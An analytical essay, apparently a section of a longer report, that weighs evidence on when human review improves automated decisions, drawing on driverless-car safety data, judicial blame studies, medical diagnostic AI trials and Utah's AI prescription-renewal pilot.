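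Emanuel and Baker-Butler's 70% figure is therefore hard to defend. It is a claim about deaths, which the road data cannot yet support, and it concerns cars with automatic safety features, while Waymo mainly compares its cars with human-driven cars of every kind. It also doesn't match the serious-injury results. If human drivers had 70% more serious-injury crashes, Waymo would have 41% fewer, but Waymo reports 95% fewer, which means human drivers have nearly 20 times as many. The figure may understate Waymo's advantage, but it shouldn't be used as a measured difference in deaths.

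### The person ready to take over

Premise 2 is about a person who isn't driving but has to be ready to take over. Engineers grade driving automation from level 0 to level 5. At level 2, which many carmakers sell, software handles some of the driving while the driver watches the road and stays ready to take over. At level 3, the driver can stop watching but must take over when the car asks. Waymo's cars are at level 4 and need no supervision under certain conditions. No car has reached level 5, which would require it to drive itself anywhere.

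Supervising an automated car is difficult. IIHS warns that the monotony of level 2 automation wears down drivers' attention and that many drivers trust the system too much. Rachlinski and Wistrich (2022), in *Judging Autonomous Vehicles*, cite an estimate that a driver may need up to 40 seconds to take over after a warning. Supervision gets harder as the software improves. National Academies slides on AI in cancer care describe how people stop noticing errors once they become very rare, and present Waymo's removal of the human monitor from the car as the solution.

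Premise 2 is plausible, but Waymo's crash record doesn't prove it. The published results compare driverless cars with ordinary drivers, but a proper test would compare the same cars on the same roads with and without a supervisor. Waymo evidently thinks a supervisor is useful at some stages, since in July 2026 it was testing its software in a new model, the Hyundai Ioniq 5, with a specialist on board.

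Emanuel and Baker-Butler's comparison doesn't test premise 2 either. In a car with automatic emergency braking, a person drives and the machine can step in, whereas when a physician reviews an AI's diagnosis, the machine proposes and the person can step in. Either arrangement could work well even if the other worked badly.

The best-known failure of supervision happened in March 2018, when an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she crossed a road at night in Tempe, Arizona. She was the first pedestrian killed by a self-driving car. According to The Parliament Magazine, the car had been driving itself for just under 20 minutes and alerted its safety operator 0.2 seconds before the collision. Federal investigators found that its sensors had detected Herzberg more than five seconds before impact, but the software failed to recognise her as a pedestrian. Uber had also disabled the manufacturer's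 emergency braking. The operator had been looking at a phone. The investigators thought an attentive operator could probably have avoided the crash, but they criticised Uber for doing too little to keep its operators alert.

Arizona prosecutors decided in 2019 not to charge Uber. In 2020 they charged the operator with negligent homicide. She pleaded guilty to endangerment, a lesser crime, in 2023 and received three years of supervised probation.

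The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a collision to protect the people inside. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Elish argued that the person closest to an automated system can similarly absorb the blame for its failure, despite having had little control over it, which protects the reputation of the system and the company behind it. The Tempe operator fits the description imperfectly, because she could have braked if she had been watching. But Uber had asked her to watch the road alone for hours in case something rare went wrong, which people do badly, and only she was punished.

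This is a serious problem for anyone who wants a human in the loop for accountability. A physician who signs forty discharges without time to check them gives the hospital somebody to blame but doesn't make patients safer. An accountable reviewer needs enough time, information and authority to change the outcome. While the European Union was drafting its AI Act, The Parliament Magazine published a proposal that regulators should require randomised trials of whether people can correct a high-risk system before relying on them to do so.

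### Rules and remote staff

American states differ on whether a driverless car needs a person inside. Arizona's governor allowed cars with nobody on board in March 2018, less than three weeks before the Tempe crash. Texas has allowed them since 2017 and bars its cities from making their own rules, though a 2025 law made commercial operators get state authorisation. California lets companies apply for a permit to operate without a driver, but the car must have a communication link to a remote operator. New York has been more cautious, and when New York City let Waymo test a few cars in 2025, it required a trained specialist behind the wheel. Federal regulators have focused on the vehicles and crash reports and largely left this question to the states.

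Driverless car systems still include people. Waymo's *Advice, Not Control* (2026) reports that the company had about 70 remote assistance agents on duty at any time in February 2026 for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or about one for every 43. In a confusing situation, a car can request information or advice from an agent, but its software still does the driving. Waymo has centres in Arizona, Michigan and two cities in the Philippines. According to The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026), only a team in the United States that handles crashes and other safety incidents can move a stopped car.

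This resembles the selective referral that worked best in the fact-checking experiment. It also has a weakness that appears when many cases arrive at once. In December 2025 a fire at a substation cut power to about 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco and put out traffic lights across a third of the city. Slotkin (2026), in *Why We Demand Perfect Machines Yet Tolerate Human Carnage*, describes how Waymo's cars sent requests for confirmation at dark intersections faster than the remote staff could answer them. Some cars stopped with their hazard lights flashing while drivers honked and went round them. Waymo reported that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark intersections that day without a crash.

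Slotkin, a neurosurgeon, thinks the coverage of the stopped cars shows a double standard, since human drivers kill more than a hundred Americans on an average day without making the news. The complaint is fair, but the power cut also shows that an institution whose algorithms refer difficult cases to people needs enough people for when many cases become difficult at once. A hospital could face the same problem in an epidemic.

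It is hard to know how well other companies prepare for this. Senator Edward Markey asked seven of them about their remote staff, and his office found a "patchwork of safety practices" and little openness about them. The office's *Remote Backseat Operators* (2026) argues that cars with nobody on board need much stricter safeguards for remote assistance than cars with a human backup.

### How judges assign blame

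When a driverless car hurts someone, a judge may have to decide how much its owner should pay. Rachlinski and Wistrich tested whether judges treat such cars as they treat human drivers. They gave 967 trial judges, nearly all from the United States, a short description of a taxi that hit a pedestrian after glare from a mirrored building blinded either the human driver or the car's sensors. The judges read that driverless and human-driven taxis had similar accident rates.

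In the first study, 531 judges divided the fault between the taxi and a pedestrian who had been jaywalking and glancing at her phone. On average, they assigned 52% of the fault to a self-driving taxi and 43% to a human driver. This difference would often have decided whether the pedestrian got any money, because the rules let her recover only if the taxi was at least half to blame. Among judges who read about the self-driving taxi, 67% put its share that high, compared with 51% of those who read about a human driver.

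The other 436 judges set damages for pain and suffering in a case where the taxi company had already accepted full liability. The average award was $330,000 when the taxi drove itself and $256,000 when a person drove. This result is less reliable because more than a fifth of the judges gave no figure, a few very large awards pulled up the averages, and the median was $100,000 in both versions. A statistical test that allowed for the uneven awards still found a difference.

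Rachlinski and Wistrich conclude that the judges were biased against the machine, but their results on fault have a more charitable explanation. Glare can dazzle any driver for a moment, but if a car can't cope with it, its engineers may have tested it poorly, and a judge might reasonably consider that worse. This reasoning doesn't explain as easily why the judges awarded more money for the same injury when the car was driverless. Rachlinski and Wistrich suggest that some judges may have imagined the driverless car's collision as faster, because a person might have braked at the last moment.

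Rachlinski and Wistrich cite experiments in which a human and a machine shared control and both made mistakes. Participants blamed the human more, though one smaller study found no difference. If courts do the same, a company may have a legal reason to keep a supervisor in the car even when that person doesn't make it safer. A hospital could have the same reason to keep having a physician sign an AI's diagnosis.

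### Which professional decisions resemble driving

Premise 4 is the weakest part of the argument, partly because people widely agree on what good driving is. Nearly everyone wants to arrive in reasonable time without hurting anybody. If that is the goal, even a modest reduction in crashes is worth having. Waymo cites a RAND Corporation model in which introducing slightly safer cars early prevented more harm than waiting years for much safer ones.

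Bail has no such agreed goal. Releasing more defendants spares some people needless jail, but more defendants then miss court or commit crimes, and people disagree about how to weigh these effects. Treatment can involve a similar choice, because two patients with the same cancer may want different things. UVA Research News' *The Crucial Responsibilities Doctors Must Never Offshore to AI* (2026) describes an argument by two physicians, Parsons and Rodman, that humans should remain responsible for weighing a patient's circumstances and answering for the result, however accurate AI becomes. Their point about circumstances is strong when the patient's wishes are unclear. But a legislature could set the trade-off for bail, and a patient could tell an algorithm what matters to them. Disagreement about goals is a reason for people to set the goals, which they can still do when algorithms make the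 decisions, and doesn't by itself require a professional to make every decision.

Crashes are also unusually easy to count because they are visible whether a human or a machine was driving. Even so, IIHS judged that only 22% of the 736 crashes it examined were serious enough for a person to report. Courts have no similar count of the defendants they jailed needlessly, and for a ruling on a point of law there may be nothing to count.

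Feedback on driving arrives quickly, and a company can act on it across its whole fleet. Skeptic's *Driverless Cars and Human Error* reports that Waymo recalled 3,871 cars in 2026 after 13 incidents in which cars entered closed freeway construction zones, though no crashes or injuries resulted. A hospital could correct a diagnostic algorithm almost as fast once it knew about an error, but it might take months to discover that the algorithm had been missing a slow-growing cancer. A school might need years to find out that an AI tutor had taught algebra badly.

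Time also affects whether premise 2 transfers. A supervisor in a car may have a second or two to notice a problem and act, after hours in which nothing happened. A judge can spend a morning on a case, and a physician can often order another test. The supervisor's difficulties are therefore little guide to how well review works in court or in hospital. Reviewers there can certainly do harm, as the radiologists who double-counted the AI's evidence did, but for different reasons, so the evidence has to come from their own work. A car can also stop when its software is uncertain, which is fairly safe, whereas postponing a bail decision leaves the defendant in jail.

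Nobody expects a driver to justify each turn of the wheel. After a crash, the victim wants compensation and the regulator wants to know the cause. If the car was driverless, the victim can sue the company and the regulator can ground its fleet, though no driver will lose a licence or go to prison. San Francisco Supervisor Jackie Fielder therefore went too far when she complained in Hoodline's *Trauma Surgeon Says Waymo Data Proves Robotaxis Save Lives* (2025) that with a driverless car "there is no one to hold accountable". Holding a company liable is a less complete answer when an algorithm replaces a judge, because defendants are entitled to know why the court ruled against them, partly so that they can appeal. Pupils also need to know why an essay lost marks if they are to write a better one.

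The possibility of appeal can work in the algorithm's favour, however. A driverless car has to be right the first time because an appeal cannot undo a collision, but a person can often correct a wrong mark or a wrongly refused prescription. That makes it safer to let the algorithm decide first, provided that people know they can appeal and the appeal comes before much harm is done. An appeal is much less help to a defendant who has already lost a job after three days in jail.

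Someone who insists on driving when a machine would do it more safely also endangers pedestrians who never agreed to the risk, which is a good reason to give that preference less weight. A patient who insists on a human physician mostly endangers themselves, so society has less reason to overrule them. Bail is closer to driving, because a poor decision to release someone can harm a stranger. But a poor decision to detain harms the defendant, who had no choice about who made it.

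The professional decisions most like driving are narrow, frequent diagnoses that soon prove right or wrong, such as whether a patient with chest pain is having a heart attack. Marking questions with fixed answers is also similar, as is renewing some routine prescriptions, if someone follows up on the patients. Bail decisions are somewhat similar because they involve a prediction that a court can partly check, but people dispute the goal and the court owes the defendant reasons. Essay marking has no independent right answer and pupils need an explanation, though a second examiner can correct a bad mark. Decisions about what a law means, which risks a patient should accept and how to teach a particular child are much less like driving, and Waymo's record is almost no guide to who should make them.

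## Physicians and AI that diagnoses and treats alone

Deciding whether a patient with chest pain is having a heart attack is one of the medical tasks most like driving. *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?*, an essay by Ezekiel Emanuel, Abe Baker-Butler, Neal Khosla and Vinod Khosla, makes a much broader claim that covers a large part of a physician's thinking. It appeared in August 2026 in JAMA, the journal of the American Medical Association. The association insists that physicians must stay in the loop. The two sides have since argued over a handful of studies, which cover some parts of a physician's work much better than others.

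### What the essay claims

Emanuel and his co-authors argue that language models already match or outperform physicians at five tasks. Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) lists these as gathering information from patients, diagnosing, choosing tests, recommending treatments, and managing some chronic diseases, such as diabetes and osteoarthritis. All five are mental work, while people still perform surgery and colonoscopies and deliver babies because robots can't yet do these alone.

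The essay next argues that once AI is reliably better at one of these tasks, a physician who checks its work will make it worse. Its main support is the pooled experiments in which people lowered the accuracy of a better machine. *Ezekiel Emanuel* (Southwick, 2026) reports that Emanuel illustrates the point with an AI that is right 99.9% of the time. The arithmetic of review supports him at that accuracy, but the figure is hypothetical, and no AI in the studies below came close to it.

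Emanuel and his co-authors forecast that superior autonomous AI will probably be ready for "some, maybe many, workflows" by 2030. Adoption could take longer, since Emanuel says nobody has settled how to approve such systems, who is liable for their mistakes or how to pay for them.

Most of the evidence comes from simulations. In one study, OpenAI's o3 put the correct diagnosis first in 60% of 377 complex cases, while 20 internal medicine physicians did so in 15.9% of a subset of 302. In another study, which used published case conferences, a Microsoft system beat generalists who worked without colleagues or search engines, at 19.1% lower cost per case. In both studies, somebody had already written up every case. Newer models have overtaken o3, which dates from 2025, so its score probably understates what AI can now do with a written case. It is much weaker evidence of what AI can do with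 a patient whose case nobody has written up.

Emanuel and his co-authors acknowledge this gap. The cardiologist Eric Topol objects that their conclusion "remains unproven" without studies in real practice. Emanuel answers that unsettled rules on approval, liability and payment hold such studies back. His answer is only partly convincing, because a hospital can have an AI write a plan for each real patient, hide the plan from everyone involved in the patient's care, and later compare it with what the physician did, as Google and a Boston hospital did in 2025.

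Two of the four authors also stand to gain if readers agree with them. Vinod Khosla has invested in OpenAI and in Curai Health, a virtual primary care company that Neal Khosla runs. Sharma, in *Insights from Anjana Sharma, MD, MAS*, wonders whether this is the strongest possible conflict of interest. The oncologist Vinay Prasad finds the complaint selective, because most JAMA essays come from people who profit from what they recommend. Others in this debate have similar interests. Dr. Krumholz, who told Kolata in *A.I. Is Making Doctors Answer a Question* that AI already outpaces physicians at diagnosis, co-founded two start-ups that use AI to interpret medical data. The American Medical Association represents physicians, whose work is at stake. These interests don't show who is right, but they are a good reason to check who ran and paid for each study.

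### Gathering the facts

Robert Wachter, who chairs the department of medicine at the University of California, San Francisco, replied to the essay in a post called *On Straw Men and Doormen*. He agreed that AI will often beat physicians at diagnosis and treatment decisions when it starts from a curated set of facts, and that physicians who intervene may sometimes get in the way. But patients usually don't know which facts matter, so a physician has to ask questions to find them out.

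Wachter's evidence was an Oxford study, *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026). Bean and colleagues gave 1,298 British adults written medical scenarios and asked them what was wrong and how urgently they should seek help. Some could consult GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, all 2024 models that newer ones have since overtaken. When the researchers gave the scenarios directly to the models, the models named a relevant condition about 95% of the time. People who consulted the models named one less than 35% of the time, no better than people who used whatever they would normally use at home.

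In the rejoinder that Wachter published, Emanuel and Baker-Butler call this "just a bad study". They object that the participants were describing somebody else's symptoms, so a participant could describe a patient's worst headache ever to the AI as just a bad headache. They think a real patient would have said how bad it was and repeated it when the AI asked.

Emanuel and Baker-Butler are right that reading about a headache is different from having one. The study also scored the participant's final answer, and participants often left out a condition that the model had suggested. Such omissions wouldn't matter if the AI recorded the diagnosis itself. The result is a good reason not to leave people alone with a general chatbot of that generation, but a much weaker reason to reject an AI designed to interview patients. Still, they assume that real patients report their symptoms accurately, and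 many don't.

Those who argue that AI can interview patients well cite Google's Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer, or AMIE. In *Towards conversational diagnostic artificial intelligence* (2025), Tu and colleagues had actors play patients in 159 scenarios and consult either AMIE or a primary care physician by text chat. Specialists approved of how AMIE drew out the patient's complaint in 97% of consultations, compared with 50% for the physicians. For medication history the figures were 68% and 45%, and for family history 50% and 21%.

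Those are large differences, but the test suited AMIE. Physicians are used to seeing and hearing their patients, and few consult by typing. They also skip questions whose answers they expect to change nothing, which can look careless to someone grading the interview. The patients were actors who had learned their symptoms from a script, and real patients might not answer as fully or consistently. AMIE ran on PaLM 2, a Google model from 2023, so a current system would probably interview at least as thoroughly.

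### Real patients with everyday complaints

Emanuel and Baker-Butler's most impressive evidence comes from Cedars-Sinai Connect, a virtual clinic in California. Each patient first answers about 25 questions in a five-minute chat. An AI combines the answers with the patient's medical record and suggests diagnoses, prescriptions, tests and referrals. The patient then sees a physician by video. In *Comparison of Initial Artificial Intelligence (AI) and Final Physician Recommendations*, Zeltzer, Kugler and colleagues (2025) had experienced physicians grade the AI's suggestions and the treating physicians' final decisions for 461 visits from June and July 2024.

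| Grade | AI's suggestions | Physician's decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal | 77.1% | 67.1% |
| Reasonable | 9.1% | 12.1% |
| Inadequate | 11.1% | 16.1% |
| Potentially harmful | 2.8% | 4.6% |

The graders preferred the AI in 20.8% of visits and the physician in 11.3%, and scored them equally in the rest. Emanuel and Baker-Butler conclude that physicians did worse than the AI even with its advice available, and that AI can outperform physicians without curated facts.

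The first conclusion doesn't follow, because physicians had to scroll down to see the AI's advice and the researchers couldn't tell who had done so. If most never did, the study compared the AI with unaided physicians, and it can't show what happens when a physician reviews an AI's work. Zeltzer and colleagues drew nearly the opposite lesson, that AI advice could improve physicians' decisions if clinics displayed it better.

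K Health developed the AI and paid for the study. Eight of its employees are among the authors, and its staff helped extract the data and grade the cases. The graders knew which recommendations came from the AI. Shahriar, in *Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Medicine*, adds that graders disagreed widely in more than half of the visits where the AI and the physician differed, which is surprising for such simple complaints.

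The study covered only five groups of symptoms, chosen because the AI had done well on them before, and it still withheld its advice in 133 of the 639 visits with complete records because it wasn't confident enough. Zeltzer and colleagues left those visits out of the comparison, though somebody still had to treat the patients. The clinic was in effect using the selective referral that worked best in the fact-checking experiment, so its results support dividing up the cases more than giving them all to the AI.

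Urinary symptoms made up about a fifth of the visits but accounted for nearly two thirds of the AI's net advantage. For coughs, sore throats and other respiratory symptoms, the graders preferred the AI in 15.9% of visits and the physician in 11.7%. In Cedars-Sinai's *Artificial Intelligence Has Potential to Aid Physician Decisions During Virtual Urgent Care* (2025), Joshua Pevnick, one of the study's senior authors, says the AI was especially good at flagging urinary infections that might resist antibiotics and suggesting a culture before treatment. A prompt on the physician's screen might provide much of that benefit.

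Physicians did better when the patient's story changed. Some patients mentioned a recent Covid infection only on video, or contradicted what they had typed about being short of breath. Physicians could also see a burst blood vessel in an eye, and they were better at avoiding unnecessary trips to the emergency department. So Wachter's point about drawing out the facts holds for some real patients, even though the AI usually did well with the facts it had collected itself.

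At least one of the two recommendations was optimal in about 86% of visits, compared with 77% for the AI alone. A reviewer who always knew which one to follow could have done considerably better than the AI, but the study can't show whether any real physician would know.

K Health's system combined rules from medical guidelines with several machine-learning models trained on records from an online clinic. It was not a language model. Current language models can converse much more freely, so the results are only a rough guide to how they would perform.

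The newest study with real patients, *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026), tested a version of AMIE built on Google's language model Gemini 2.5 Pro. Between April and November 2025, 100 adults with urgent-care appointments at a Boston clinic chatted with it up to five days before their visit. A physician watched every chat on a shared screen, ready to stop it if the patient seemed to be in danger or distress, and never had to. That is reassuring, but with only 100 patients, the true rate of chats that need stopping could be as high as 3%.

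Eight weeks later, the researchers looked up each patient's final diagnosis. AMIE had listed it in 90% of cases and put it among its top three in 75%. Clinicians who didn't know which plans came from AMIE rated its diagnoses and treatment plans about as good overall as those of the physicians who saw the patients, but they found the physicians' plans more practical and more cost-effective.

This looks more like a tie than a win for either side, though the physicians had advantages. They saw the patients and had AMIE's transcript and list of diagnoses, whereas AMIE had only the chat. Reading that list may also have moved the physicians' diagnoses closer to AMIE's, which would inflate its score. The study excluded emergencies, pregnant patients, mental health complaints and people whose main language wasn't English. Google has since released stronger models, which might close the gap in practicality.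 But AMIE treated nobody, since neither the patients nor their physicians saw its treatment plans, and every patient had an appointment with a physician after the chat.

### One radiologist instead of two

MASAI, a Swedish trial of breast screening, tested the effects of using AI to reduce the number of radiologists who read a mammogram. Two radiologists normally read every screening mammogram in Sweden. Kristina Lång of Lund University and her colleagues randomly assigned more than 100,000 women to this double reading or to screening with Transpara, a commercial program that gives each mammogram a risk score. In the Transpara group, one radiologist read most of the scans, and two read those with the highest scores.

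The radiologists in the Transpara group did 44% fewer readings and found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 in the group without it. The rate of false alarms was similar. Finding more cancers isn't always a benefit, since some would never have caused harm, so the main measure was the rate of interval cancers, which are found between screenings and were often missed by a reader. In January 2026 the researchers reported 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with Transpara and 1.76 without it. The difference could be due to chance, but the results were enough to conclude that screening with Transpara was no worse.

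MASAI is strong evidence for removing the second radiologist from most scans, but not for removing both, because a radiologist still read every mammogram. It also doesn't test Emanuel's claim that physicians make a better AI's results worse, because no group had its scans read by Transpara alone. Transpara, which its makers have updated since the trial began in 2021, is a specialised image reader, so the results have little bearing on language models that interview patients.

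### Better decisions and better health

Interval cancers directly affect patients' health, but most of the other studies measure something further from it, such as whether an expert approves of a plan. Ranji, who warned against confusing process with outcome, points to a randomised trial of a language-model assistant in Kenyan primary care clinics. The assistant improved how clinicians documented diagnoses and treatment plans, but treatments still failed about as often.

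An earlier study at Penda Health, a network of clinics in Nairobi, had looked more promising. According to *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025), clinicians with an assistant based on GPT-4o made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors, as judged by physicians who reviewed the visits. Ranji's objection applies to this result too.

The Kenyan trial is a good reason not to assume that better paperwork means better health, but it is weak evidence against autonomous AI. Clinicians made the decisions in that trial, so Emanuel could reply that they failed to use good advice. Many primary care patients also recover whatever the treatment, so it is hard for better decisions to change the overall result. The demand for evidence about patient outcomes applies to physicians as well. Emanuel admits that nobody knows exactly how often they misdiagnose, so there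 is no proper baseline for judging AI.

One trial cited in the JAMA essay measured the results of treatment. Researchers randomly assigned 32 adults with type 2 diabetes to adjust their insulin with a voice assistant or with ordinary care from clinicians. Patients with the assistant reached their best dose in a median of 15 days, compared with more than 56 days for the others. The assistant applied dosing rules that clinicians had chosen and did not devise the treatment plan itself. Its advantage probably came from adjusting doses more often than a busy clinic can, rather than from better judgement.

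### Choosing with the patient

In the same week as the JAMA essay, the American Medical Association and the Digital Medicine Society released a framework for the physician's role. As Axios describes it, individual tasks will change, but physicians have lasting responsibilities for human connection, clinical judgement and the responsible use of technology. Southwick quotes a passage that makes physicians responsible for balancing risks and fitting decisions to each patient's circumstances, preferences and goals. John Whyte, the association's chief executive, told Axios that performing a diagnostic test isn't in itself the practice of medicine, which he called "an art".

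That reply may concede more than Whyte intended. If diagnosis is only one part of medicine, AI could take it over without replacing physicians, and the case for keeping them has to rest on everything else they do. *Six physician groups push back on claims that AI is better informed* (Littrell, 2026) reports that in October, a day after the US health secretary praised AI second opinions, the association and five specialty societies protested that describing AI as smarter than physicians diminishes physicians' expertise. Physicians may well deserve more respect, but a patient with two conflicting recommendations needs to know which one is better.

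Andrew Parsons and Adam Rodman, writing in Annals of Internal Medicine that month, accept that AI can match or exceed physicians at diagnosing from written cases and medical records. But they argue that choosing a treatment means choosing which risks a particular patient should take. Medical guidelines rely on trials in particular populations, and a patient may have several diseases at once or want something that the trials didn't measure. UVA Research News quotes their view that "deviating from the technically correct answer is often good medicine". For example, an 85-year-old might refuse a drug that prolongs life because it makes her too dizzy to leave the house.

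The Boston study, which Rodman helped to lead, gives this argument some support. The physicians' plans were more practical than AMIE's, even though the diagnoses were about equally good. But AMIE had only one conversation to work from. An AI that also knew the patient's insurance, working hours and past refusals might have produced a more practical plan.

Parsons and Rodman also argue that a clinician who is accountable for the result and expects to see the patient again weighs the options differently from a system with nothing to lose. That is plausible, but having something to lose can also distort a decision. A physician who fears a lawsuit may order a scan that the patient doesn't need. And physicians often don't expect to see the patient again. In the Boston clinic, for example, the physician who handled an urgent visit was not necessarily the patient's regular one.

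They add the condition that a clinician owns a decision only if the clinician still reasons about it. A physician who signs forty discharges without checking them would not own those decisions. The argument therefore supports giving physicians more time for choices on which patients differ, but not having them approve every routine diagnosis. None of the studies described here measured whether patients received the treatment that best fitted their own goals, so whether physicians or AI are better at this remains largely untested.

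### The doorman

The doormen in Wachter's title come from an argument that the advertising executive Rory Sutherland popularized. A hotel decides that its doorman's job is to open the door, so it replaces him with an automatic door. It then discovers that he also hailed taxis, kept intruders out and made guests feel welcome. Similarly, a hospital that thinks a physician's job is to diagnose and select treatments might not discover what else physicians did until it has removed them.

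The disagreement now centres on what physicians bring beyond diagnosis and treatment. When he introduced the rejoinder in September, Wachter agreed that AI will eventually make sense of messy, real-world cases, which many physicians had expected to remain a human skill. He still thinks that Emanuel and his co-authors neglect physicians' other contributions, and that patients will probably go on valuing them.

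Emanuel and Baker-Butler answer that physicians' mistakes kill people, whereas keeping a doorman doesn't. They cite estimates that physicians misdiagnose about 12 million cases a year, and that between 15 and 35% of older people living outside institutions receive drugs that specialists consider inappropriate at their age. These failures are serious, but the estimates don't show how many mistakes an AI would make with the same patients. Even if the AI made fewer, a hospital would have to weigh the errors it avoided against whatever it lost by replacing physicians.

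Emanuel himself gave an example of such a loss when he told Southwick that hospitals will need physicians who can work without AI when a power cut or cyberattack takes the computers down. A study that compared diagnoses only on ordinary days would not measure this contribution.

The doorman argument can also prove too much, because if its defenders never have to name the physician's hidden contributions, no evidence could justify removing a physician. It would be better for a clinic to let AI handle one narrow type of visit, keep a physician on call, and record whether patients take their medicines, come back with the same problem or end up in hospital. If physicians had been doing something valuable that nobody noticed, some of those numbers should get worse.

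Some of what physicians contribute may not require a physician. Prasad agrees that patients with cancer need human contact, but guesses that an oncologist spends about 5% of the week in long conversations about the end of life. He imagines the JAMA authors proposing to pair AI with a local nurse, chosen for a good bedside manner, who visits the patient at home. For some patients, that could be better than waiting in a lobby to see a specialist.

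The bioethicist John Lantos would like AI to handle the patterns in medicine while "the human holds the care". Physicians don't always provide that care. As a patient, Lantos was unsettled by his treatment even though his doctors were excellent, followed the evidence and offered him choices.

The evidence about AI is thinnest for one part of a physician's work, accompanying a patient through illness. Patients in Boston were very satisfied with AMIE and viewed AI more favourably after using it, but each had only a single chat about one complaint before an appointment with a physician. Accompanying someone through months of chemotherapy is very different. Someone could accept everything Emanuel claims about diagnosis and still believe that seriously ill patients need a person beside them, though they might be content for that person to be a nurse.

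## AI that prescribes, and who answers for its errors

Since January 2026, people in Utah have been able to ask an AI from a company called Doctronic to renew prescriptions, such as those for blood-pressure tablets. Renewing a prescription like this usually demands much less of a physician than treating someone with chemotherapy. At first a physician approves every renewal, but if the results are good enough, the AI will renew prescriptions on its own.

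American law normally reserves prescribing for licensed professionals. Utah made an exception through a "regulatory sandbox", which lets a state office suspend particular rules while a company tests a product. The terms appear in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026). Despite the title, both sides signed it in October 2025, for 12 months with one possible extension. Doctronic's main argument for the pilot is access to care. All but five of Utah's counties have too few primary care physicians in at least some areas, and patients who can't get a renewal may stop taking their medicine.

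### What the AI may renew

The AI can extend an existing prescription by 30, 60 or 90 days. It can't start a new drug, change a patient's treatment or renew controlled substances such as opioids. Doctronic also left out injections for safety, co-founder Matt Pavelle explains in Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. The roughly 190 remaining drugs differ greatly in risk. They include vitamin C and melatonin, but also antidepressants, the blood thinner apixaban, and flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeats that can itself cause dangerous ones.

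To renew a prescription, a patient proves their identity, uploads a photograph of the bottle or label, and pays $4. The software checks a pharmacy database for a more recent prescription. It then asks about the patient's condition, side effects, allergies, other medicines and any blood tests the drug requires. If the answers fit its guidelines, it approves the renewal, which reaches the pharmacist marked as coming from an AI.

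The AI refers the request to a physician if the database shows a newer prescription with a different dose, the information conflicts, the drug may be causing complications, or the case is too complex for its guidelines. The patient can ask for a physician at any point, and the pharmacist can send a renewal back to a physician. Medical Economics (2026) reports that patients whom the AI doesn't clear can have a free video visit.

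Under the agreement, physicians check less as the pilot goes on:

| Phase | Patients | What physicians check |
|---|---|---|
| One | First 250 | Every renewal, before it goes to the pharmacy |
| Two | Next 1,000 | Every renewal, afterwards |
| Three | All later patients | 5–10% of renewals each month |

Phase one keeps a human in the loop. In phase two, a physician may discover a mistake only after the patient has collected the drug. Phase three reassigns the decision to the AI, with an audit. The details seem to have changed since the signing. According to Deseret News (2026), the AI must complete 250 renewals in each of nine drug classes before it leaves phase one. Fierce Healthcare describes a lighter phase two, in which Doctronic checks only 10% of cases.

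### What the pilot has found

The first results cover five months. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing physician agreed 91% of the time. In the other 9%, the physician wanted more information, such as a lab result, according to ACDIS's *Clinicians mostly agreed with AI prescribing pilot’s renewal recommendations*. Doctronic prefers to quote 97%, which counts a renewal as appropriate if either the first physician or a second one approved it. Only the renewals that the first physician had questioned went to a second, so the second review could only raise the figure.

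The AI sent the remaining 28% of cases to physicians, who thought it had been too cautious in 31% of them. The state welcomed this caution in a new system. But all the reviewing physicians worked with Doctronic, and the state has since asked ten volunteer clinicians to look at the results.

Later figures are less encouraging. Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026) reports data that the Utah broadcaster KUER published in October. From January to September, the AI completed fewer than 600 of 2,317 requests. This is hard to reconcile with the earlier 72%, unless many people gave up or proved ineligible before the AI reached a recommendation. With fewer than 600 renewals, at most two of the nine classes could have passed 250, so the AI was still far from working alone.

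In 13 of the renewals that physicians reviewed, two physicians disagreed with the AI over a safety concern. If physicians reviewed every completed renewal, that is slightly more than 2%. A disputed renewal isn't necessarily harmful. Doctronic reports no adverse events, and its analysis of early disagreements rated none above "minor-to-moderate risk", according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. But the same rate would matter more in phase three, because physicians who sampled 10% of renewals could expect to see only two of the about 22 in every 1,000 that would be open to dispute.

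Nobody can say whether 2% is good or bad, because the pilot doesn't compare the AI's renewals with ordinary ones. Doctronic notes in its proposal that clinicians often renew prescriptions without any contact with the patient. The state could find out how the two compare by mixing the AI's renewals with those of ordinary clinics and asking independent physicians to judge them without knowing which came from the AI.

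### The objections

In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board asked the state to suspend the pilot. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) argued that every refill requires a fresh clinical assessment, because patients may otherwise stay on outdated treatment for months or years. *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (ABC News, 2026), an Associated Press story, reports that board members first learned of the pilot from the news.

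The state refused. In its *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), the Utah Department of Commerce stressed that a physician was still reviewing every renewal. That was a good reason not to stop phase one, but it didn't address the board's worry about what happens after that phase. The board's argument is weaker than it looks, though, because the board compares the AI with a careful reassessment that many patients never get from their physicians.

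A harder objection to answer is that the AI may lack the medical information it needs. Nonalgorithmic describes an August article in JAMA Internal Medicine by Jaiswal, Gorijavolu and colleagues, who found nothing in the public documents to show that the AI has access to lab results or physicians' notes. "Rules cannot escalate on data the system does not see," they wrote. Levothyroxine, a thyroid drug on the list, is safe only with regular blood tests. The AI asks patients whether they have had their tests, but patients may not know the results. A more capable model would have the same problem, but access to records might solve it. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026), the state considered making such access a condition of the pilot.

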